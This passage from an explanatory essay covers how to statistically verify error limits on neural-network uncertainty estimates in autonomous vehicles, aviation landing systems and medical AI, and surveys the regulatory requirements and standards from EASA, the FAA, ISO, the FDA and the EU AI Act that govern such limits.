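In the worst case, the rate is therefore either exactly at the goal or just above the limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues set the goal at one hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than the 275 million that the ordinary test requires. For a less demanding task, such as a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 cases with a goal of 1 in 10,000, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal needs 830 cases, while the ordinary test requires 2,995.

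The method needs less data because it relies on high confidence in a claim much stronger than the one under test, so it helps only if that confidence has a good basis. For vehicles, the researchers suggest basing this confidence on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes deriving it from the network's development, for example from proofs that small changes to an input don't change the output. That seems a much weaker basis, because such proofs don't show that the output is correct.

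A single failure can also eliminate the advantage. For a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles and 90% prior confidence, the method requires about 190 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, it requires 3.9 billion miles in total.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, allowed for the possibility that each result depends on the one before. As failure-free results accumulated, the guaranteed confidence first rose and then fell towards zero. A long run without failures might mean the system is good, but it might also mean conditions stayed easy. Beyond some point, more results of the same kind can't rule out the second explanation.

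Simulation can supply cases that are rare on the road or in the air. Importance sampling makes difficult cases more frequent in the simulation, then weights each failure by how common its case is in real use compared with the simulation. Suppose a landing camera fails only when the sun is low, which happens on 1% of approaches. To show an overall failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, testers need to show a rate of at most 1 in 100 when the sun is low. This takes 299 simulated approaches instead of 29,956 ordinary ones.

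The calculation assumes that low sun occurs in 1% of approaches, that the camera almost never fails in other conditions, and that simulated glare affects both the network and its uncertainty estimate as real glare does. Only tests with real images can support the last assumption. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles and about 20 million real ones, so most of the evidence from such a programme depends on the simulator.

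The remaining option is to gather evidence in service. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a small fleet starts under tight limits and expands as its record of safe operation grows. For example, after 2,995 approaches without a failure, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so the next 100 approaches should produce at most 0.1 failures on average. The operator can then permit those 100 approaches and recalculate the bound. The scheme assumes that future use resembles past use, and it exposes people to the risk before anyone has shown that it is acceptable.

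It also assumes that someone notices the failures. An error beyond the stated bound often causes no harm, so the operator needs an independent reference to detect it, such as precise satellite positions recorded on each approach. Rejections are harder to judge. If a car brakes because of high uncertainty and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a collision. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, which requires another model.

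Service records should distinguish from the start between dangers a safety monitor missed and false alarms it raised. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records only that the monitor failed, even a method designed to be cautious can give too favourable a result.

### Uncertainty about the safety argument

All these assumptions create uncertainty that the network's estimates cannot capture. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) calls this assurance uncertainty, a lack of confidence that the argument for a system's safety is complete and valid. The paper distinguishes it from uncertainty in the environment, in the sensors' observations and in the technical system.

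For the landing camera, a standard deviation of 2 metres describes the likely error of one output, while the test's 95% confidence accounts for how chance in the choice of approaches could have affected the result. Neither covers the possibility that the test approaches were unrepresentative, that the reference positions were wrong, or that 1% was the wrong limit. Burton and Herd sort such doubts by whether they concern the context of the argument, its evidence or its reasoning.

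More data of the same kind don't reduce doubts about whether the test approaches represent real ones. Raising the statistical confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the test approaches differ from real ones in a way that makes the result worthless, confidence in the camera stays near 95%. The money is then better spent on checking how the approaches were chosen.

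Some researchers try to combine all such doubts into one number. Burton and Herd note that the inputs to these calculations are uncertain and rest on judgement. Where engineers don't know which factors cause the errors, they don't expect the numbers to be reliable. They recommend combining measurements with qualitative arguments and revising both after the system enters service. A requirement can support this by having engineers record a reason for every assumption behind the test, and an observation that would show the assumption to be false.

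### What an update does to the evidence

Retraining changes a network's weights and can change any of its outputs. In the strict statistical sense, the new network has passed no tests, so *n* returns to zero. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to the time between significant updates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions of machine learning software is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain what has changed inside the software.

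Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much evidence from an earlier version of a vehicle could reduce the testing that a new version needs. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The table shows how many more miles version B must drive, depending on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

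| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that version B is no worse than version A, B needs more miles than A did, because the assessor had strong prior confidence in A's design but assumes nothing else about B. If the same prior confidence is justified for B, testing it from scratch takes fewer miles. For a retrained network, even 99% confidence that it is no worse than the previous version would be hard to defend without testing it again.

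The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reviewed a frozen version of Westinghouse's code and requires a new review for any later version of the method. Between two approved versions of the code, Westinghouse could list eleven corrections that might have mattered and show that each had little effect. A developer can't assess the changes to a retrained network one by one in this way, because a change to a single weight has no meaning on its own.

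Stored recordings make repeated tests much cheaper, because testers can run a new version of the network on them without another flight. This works as long as the camera wasn't steering the aircraft, since the images then don't depend on which network evaluates them. The testers must withhold the recordings from the developers and allow for the number of versions they test. For ten versions and a total error probability of 5%, each test is allowed an error probability of 0.5%. At a limit of 1 in 100, this takes 528 recorded approaches without a failure instead of 299. The calculation holds only if the results of one test don't influence the next version. Once developers have used a failed approach to improve the network, that approach belongs to the training data, and the testers need a new one.

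## Who sets the requirements, and what do they ask for now?

Every test so far has used numbers that someone had already chosen, such as a limit of 1 in 100 and a confidence of 95%. In established safety engineering, a law or a regulator sets the tolerable risk, and standards bodies define terms and methods. The manufacturer derives the limits for each component, an assessor checks the derivation and the tests, and the operator monitors the system in service. In satellite navigation, for example, the International Civil Aviation Organization specifies the integrity risk for an approach, and the engineers of WAAS and EGNOS must design their error bounds to meet it.

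Regulators have so far asked mainly that neural networks have uncertainty estimates and that developers justify how they use them. They largely let manufacturers set the limit on the estimates' errors.

### Aviation

EASA makes the most specific demands, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which can act on their own decisions while a person supervises them. Each objective has a code, and several concern the estimate in use:

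- **EXP-04:** the system should indicate the level of confidence in the network's output, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty.
- **EXP-07:** the system should monitor whether its outputs stay within a specified level of confidence.
- **EXP-08:** the results of this monitoring should be among the data that the system records.
- **SA-03:** the developer should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check in service that the design assumptions still hold.

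These objectives ensure that an estimate exists and that someone can examine it later, but not that it is right. A network that reports 0.90 with every output, because 90% of its outputs were correct in tests, arguably satisfies EXP-04. The developer also chooses the level in EXP-07. However, EASA calls calibration important in its guidance on surrogate models, networks that replace slower physical simulations.

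For the safety assessment, developers should also list every source of uncertainty and classify it as aleatory (EASA's word for aleatoric) or epistemic. They should keep aleatory uncertainty as low as practical and account for it "in a way that does not compromise safety". For epistemic uncertainty, EASA relies on learning assurance, its term for the rules on data, training and verification.

This classification has the weakness described in the first section. EASA counts sensor noise and noisy labels as aleatory, although a better sensor or more careful labelling would reduce both. It counts a gap in the training data as epistemic, so developers are to address it through good practice, without a numerical allowance, even though networks are likely to be overconfident in such gaps.

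When the safety assessment of a neural network is quantitative, EASA wants performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs. This also departs from the usual treatment of software, since engineers normally assign failure rates only to hardware and rely on disciplined development for software. Developers should also allow for the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rate on the development data and the expected error rate on new data.

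Suppose a network misses 1 runway in 1,000 on the development data, and the developer can show that the gap is at most 4 in 1,000. The developer then has to assume 5 in 1,000 in the safety assessment. If the aircraft can tolerate only 3 in 1,000, EASA suggests constraining the training to get a tighter bound, or changing the system around the network. It warns that these error rates are averages, so the rate at night could be much higher even if the bound of 5 in 1,000 holds. EASA also acknowledges that relating machine learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation.

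The concept paper can become binding for a particular aircraft, although it describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. When existing rules don't cover a new technology, EASA can impose a special condition on the applicant. One such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requests compliance with every applicable objective in Chapter C of the concept paper's first issue. The stated reason is that the rules for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover explainability. Issue 02 places EXP-04 and EXP-07 under that heading. EASA confirmed in its 2023 AI roadmap that certification projects were already using the concept papers in this way. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the agency has also worked on special conditions for large aeroplanes.

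Daedalean's visual landing system, one of the paper's examples, shows what a developer might supply. It calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway and, as AIN (2024) reports, also outputs uncertainty and validity flags. It is for daytime use in good visibility, and the pilot keeps full authority.

At first, EASA will not accept neural networks at the two most demanding assurance levels, which aviation normally assigns to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also doesn't let developers lower the level for items inside the AI component, so they can't add an uncertainty estimate there to justify a lower level for the network. This guidance therefore excludes the functions where a limit on unflagged errors is most needed.

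Two newer documents may change this. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA's plan for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on Issue 02, so the objectives on confidence are a likely starting point for formal rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the rulemaking phase from 2024 to 2027.

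In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. Issue 03 extends the paper to systems that operate with little or no human involvement and to techniques such as reinforcement learning. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary, describes a possible reduction of one assurance level for systems shown to make flying safer overall. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 as proposals and did not mention a second NPA.

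*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives. EASA expects industry standards to fill part of this gap. The main candidate is ARP6983/ED-324, from a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. This process standard covers how to specify, train and verify a network, but a manufacturer that follows it still has to decide how often a stated error bound may fail.

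The FAA, the US aviation regulator, published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The agency plans to introduce AI in small steps, starting with less critical uses, and to use industry standards. These principles guide the FAA's own work and don't set limits for an uncertainty estimate.

The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) comes closer to a testable requirement. It asks developers to define performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. If AI replaces an existing function, developers must consider whether that function's targets are still acceptable. The MAA's notice thus covers the conditions, limit and statistical confidence from the landing camera template. However, its targets concern the AI component's performance in general, so a developer would still have to apply them to the uncertainty estimate.

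### Roads

The new UN regulation on automated driving, which binds the countries that choose to apply it, sets the tolerable risk by comparison with a competent human driver. The US death rate in the previous section covers all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. A competent driver presumably does better, but someone has to judge by how much.

ISO standards describe how to get from there to requirements for the components. ISO 21448 has a clause on acceptance criteria for the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), continues down to the AI system. Clause 9.5.2 covers deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", and clause 9.5.5 covers metrics, measurements and the design of thresholds. Clause 8.6 covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Another clause covers validating and approving a network again after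 retraining, when earlier test evidence tends to lose its value.

Both are voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires them. ISO/PAS 8800 is also a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard because it needs less agreement. Developers who follow its workflow are responsible for deriving thresholds themselves. This is sensible for a document that must cover systems from parking cameras to driverless taxis, but it means that a buyer cannot tell from conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 how good an uncertainty estimate is.

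### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for more evidence when an AI model poses a higher risk. In slides on AI models, the agency rates how much the model influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. Both ratings are high if a model alone determines how closely a patient is monitored and a mistake could lead to death.

According to the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe)'s summary of FDA guidance on AI in drug development, a plan for assessing a model should include performance metrics with confidence intervals, "an estimate of uncertainty" and the model's limitations. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but companies that ignore it risk delays.

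An uncertainty estimate can apply to a model's overall accuracy or to an individual prediction. If an AI classifies 180 of 200 test cases correctly, its accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 94%. This interval shows how precisely the developer knows the accuracy, but a doctor can't use it to identify which patients are likely to have wrong results. A company could therefore follow the advice on confidence intervals by reporting this one, even if its model gives no uncertainty estimate for individual patients.

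Regulators from several countries coordinate their approach in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). IMDRF's April draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), builds on the good practice principles the forum published in 2025, which emphasize data quality, transparency, performance evaluation and expertise from several disciplines. The forum can't make law, so its documents take effect only when national regulators adopt them.

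In the European Union, makers of AI-based medical devices have to satisfy both the medical device regulations and the EU AI Act. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, explains that the device regulations cover the risks of software but don't explicitly address those specific to AI. The AI Act is meant to address these AI-specific risks.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. It doesn't mention uncertainty estimates, so a provider could declare an accuracy of 98% and supply a network that reports a confidence of 1.00 with every output. Article 9 is more helpful because it requires providers to define, before testing, metrics and probabilistic thresholds suited to the system's purpose. A provider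 could set such a threshold for the share of dangerous errors that the uncertainty estimate misses, but the law doesn't require this.

These obligations do not apply yet. Many systems were due to comply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone this, partly because the standards meant to help companies comply were late. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. Under the Act, lawmakers for those sectors must instead take its requirements into account in their own rules, and EASA's NPA 2025-07 is intended to do this for aviation.

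The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. For example, a camera that watches lift doors has a safety function if the provider intends it to stop the doors from closing on people, but not if the provider intends it only to shorten waiting times. An uncertainty monitor meant to reject dangerous outputs seems to fit the definition, but the network it monitors may not if the provider describes the network's purpose as convenience or automation.

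The Act relies on standards for technical detail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that lawmakers expected technical experts to supply the state-of-the-art methods and update them later. Companies may comply in other ways, but those that follow a standard the EU has officially recognised are presumed to meet the law. One supporting standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and applies to organisations of any size in any sector, according to iTeh's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Quality management can ensure that a company tests its uncertainty estimates, but not that it picks a demanding threshold.

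Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised an earlier draft of the Act for this reason. They considered its procedures for assessing accuracy and robustness inadequate and called for statistically valid tests. Such a test needs a precise description of the population in which the system will be used, a minimum performance that depends on the risk, and an independent random sample. Without a random sample, a supplier can meet any declared accuracy by testing on easy cases.

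### The international standard on uncertainty

The documents above treat uncertainty estimates as a detail of a larger subject. A specification devoted to them, ISO/IEC TS 25223, is in preparation. IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, the proposal for it, gives several reasons: training data often can't represent everything a system will meet, good estimates can improve monitoring in use, and research has advanced far enough for wide adoption but no standards reflect it. It lists nine related standards and projects, on subjects such as robustness and risk management, and states that none considers uncertainty quantification in detail. It also refers to a need for "objectively verifiable criteria".

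The plan for TS 25223 has separate clauses for terminology, important aspects of the subject, applications, methods, and guidance and requirements. Annexes would add explanations and use cases. This structure closely resembles that of DIN SPEC 92005, the planned basis for an international standard. If the requirements are also similar, TS 25223 will list the properties developers should consider but let them set the limits.

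An international standard usually starts as a proposal that national standards bodies vote on. They then send experts, many from companies, to a working group that writes a draft. The national bodies comment on the draft and vote again before publication. A technical specification needs less agreement than a full international standard, and its use is voluntary.

ISO/IEC registered TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, as a new project on 6 August 2024. It was still listed at that first stage in May 2026, so it seems unlikely to be finished soon. According to its ISO/IEC entry, the project belongs to a joint working group on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The group is a promising choice because people who work on protection systems are used to asking how often a component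 fails to give a warning.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is to contain requirements for AI in such systems, is further along. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems*. A technical report on the same subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469, has been available since 2024, but technical reports contain no requirements.

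The table compares the main documents by their legal force and by who or what determines the limit on errors.

| Document | Legal force | What determines the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, binding if a special condition refers to it | The level that the developer specifies |
| MAA notice | Guidance for applicants to the UK military regulator | The operating context and the risk |
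| UN regulation on automated driving | Binding where a country applies it | Comparison with a competent human driver |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | The developer's own derivation |
| FDA guidance on drugs | Not binding | The risk of the model |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | What is appropriate to the system's purpose |
| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | Voluntary once published | Still open |

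### Where the division of labour breaks down

The weakest step is deriving the limit on the estimate from the tolerable risk. In the invented example with the radar, the estimate was allowed to miss at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous errors, or 1 in 50,000 if the radar missed half of the remaining errors. Both limits were calculated by allotting the network a tenth of the tolerable risk. A manufacturer that kept the original assumption about the radar but allotted the network half of the risk would get a limit of 1 in 200. The tolerable risk is the same in all three cases, but the limits differ by a factor of up to 250.

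Such differences are small for ordinary components because engineers have decades of failure rates for valves and relays, and assessors know which assumptions are reasonable. Nobody has a comparable record for uncertainty estimates, so an assessor can check the manufacturer's arithmetic but has little basis for rejecting its assumptions. EASA's conference paper suggests questions that authorities could ask applicants, on topics such as validation evidence, data and the role of people. None of these questions covers how the system estimates its own uncertainty or how often that estimate is wrong.

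One company may supply the network with its standard deviations, another may build the filter that uses them, and a hospital or an airline may choose the rejection threshold. The right limit depends on all of these choices. As the section on human decisions showed, the best threshold for a specialist with enough time is wrong for one who is short of time, and the manufacturer may know neither specialist. Even if a supplier delivers calibrated estimates as promised, the complete system can fail because the filter treats correlated errors as independent.

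The operator often can't detect errors in accepted outputs unless it has an independent reference. EASA asks developers to decide before approval which data to record. If those data include the stated confidence but no reference position, the operator won't be able to tell whether the confidence was justified, even after years of flights.

### Should regulators fix the numbers?

A regulator could end the differences between manufacturers by prescribing the limit itself. Buyers could then compare products, an assessor could fail one without a long argument, and a manufacturer couldn't relax its target after a bad test. The limits for satellite navigation and the nuclear industry's 95/95 criterion are precedents.

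The opposing view is that regulators should set a goal and let each manufacturer argue how its system reaches it. An unreported loss of traffic detection is less severe when a system advises a pilot than when it flies the aircraft, so one limit for all traffic detectors would be too strict for some or too lax for others. A regulator could also set a limit on the wrong quantity. For example, the detector that was overconfident at night would have met a requirement for an expected calibration error below 0.02. Rules also change more slowly than the methods for producing estimates, which change every year.

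These objections apply more strongly to a fixed number for a type of network than to one for a type of operation. The limits for satellite navigation are based on what an aircraft needs on an approach, whatever equipment calculates its position. The same limits could apply to a landing camera, which would fit the MAA's advice to consider existing targets. The requirement would then be clear, but testers could not verify it with flights alone. They would need about 15 million independent approaches without a failure to show an integrity risk of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach with 95% confidence.

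For the rarest failures, manufacturers therefore need a justified argument, because no feasible test can replace it. But where a test can check a limit, relying on argument alone encourages manufacturers to choose the measure that makes their product look best. A regulator can prevent this without knowing the right limit for each product. It can fix the statistical confidence, require manufacturers to state their measure and limit before the test, and set a minimum for retention. Article 9 of the AI Act already includes the central requirement, to define metrics and thresholds in advance.

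### One standard for all sectors or separate rules?

A common standard would help most with vocabulary, which is currently confusing. EASA asks for a "level of confidence", meaning confidence in a single output of the network, but the MAA uses the same phrase for how sure the testers are that the system meets its target. In guidance summarized by DiMe, the FDA asks for "an estimate of uncertainty" as part of evaluating a model. A supplier who sells the same camera software for drones, cars and hospitals could meet one of these requirements and mistakenly believe it had met them all.

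Industries can also share methods. The formula for coverage and the number of test cases needed to check a limit of 1 in 100 are the same whether the network processes images of runways or tumours. Small industries without their own experts would benefit most from a shared description of these methods.

Each sector needs its own limits and test populations. A filter in a landing system may be able to compensate for one bad image, but in breast screening one bad image can mean a missed cancer. Aviation can list runways and visibility ranges as test conditions, while a hospital needs to list scanners, age groups and tissue types. Similarly, EASA offers its work to other countries as a source of common questions and terms, but does not suggest that they copy its regulatory model unchanged.

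Under the 2026 amendment, the European Commission can limit a requirement of the AI Act for certain products if the rules of their sector protect people equally well. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but equal protection will be hard to judge for uncertainty estimates, because both sets of rules may lack a limit to compare. The MDCG itself found that the medical device rules don't explicitly address AI risks, which is a reason to use this power sparingly for medical devices.

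### Who should choose the limits?

Industry is well qualified to write the technical parts of the requirements because its engineers know how sensors fail, have most of the data, and can tell which tests are feasible. Authorities often lack this knowledge. EASA's list of questions includes what expertise an authority needs and what it should ask independent experts to assess.

The same people usually have something to gain. A company that helps to write a standard can steer it towards what its product already does, and researchers may favour properties that their own method provides, a concern already noted in DIN SPEC 92005. The critics of the AI Act also have an interest. One of the three, Thomas Doms, is responsible for AI services at TÜV Austria, which would gain business if the law required more testing. This doesn't make their statistical argument wrong, and anyone can check it. Interests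 matter more when readers can't check the reasoning, for example when a threshold is based on unpublished accident data.

Excluding interested parties would leave few people who could write a useful standard, so it seems better to limit how much depends on them. A manufacturer can choose its method while an independent assessor selects and keeps the test data. Companies can also publish how they derived their limits, so that others can question assumptions such as a radar missing only 1 error in 100. They will object that this reveals trade secrets, which is a reasonable argument for withholding the network's design and training data, but a much weaker one for withholding the share of dangerous errors that the public is supposed to tolerate.

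Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgment, so experts in statistics have no special authority on how many deaths to accept in exchange for automated driving, or on who should bear the risk. EASA surveyed aviation professionals about AI, and according to CAPA, 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one of the scenarios presented. Respondents also called for robust regulation and supervision by the authorities. Passengers may have different views.

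The public can comment on many drafts. EASA gave people ten weeks to comment on Issue 03, and the British standards body BSI published the proposal for TS 25223 with a comment form. Few passengers or patients will notice such a consultation, and fewer will recognise that a clause on "threshold design" affects how many dangerous errors a system lets through. Cost can also keep people from reading the requirements. A pedestrian who wants to know what ISO/PAS 8800 requires of cars has to buy it from ISO, whereas DIN gives its document away.

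Parliaments and regulators should decide in public how much risk is tolerable, and leave experts only the job of turning that decision into technical requirements. This is how the work is meant to be divided, but some of the experts' part also involves choosing between harms. In the breast screening service described earlier, a stricter threshold would have saved review time but missed a cancer. Engineers can calculate this trade-off, but the women who attend screening have at least as good a claim to say whether it is worth making.
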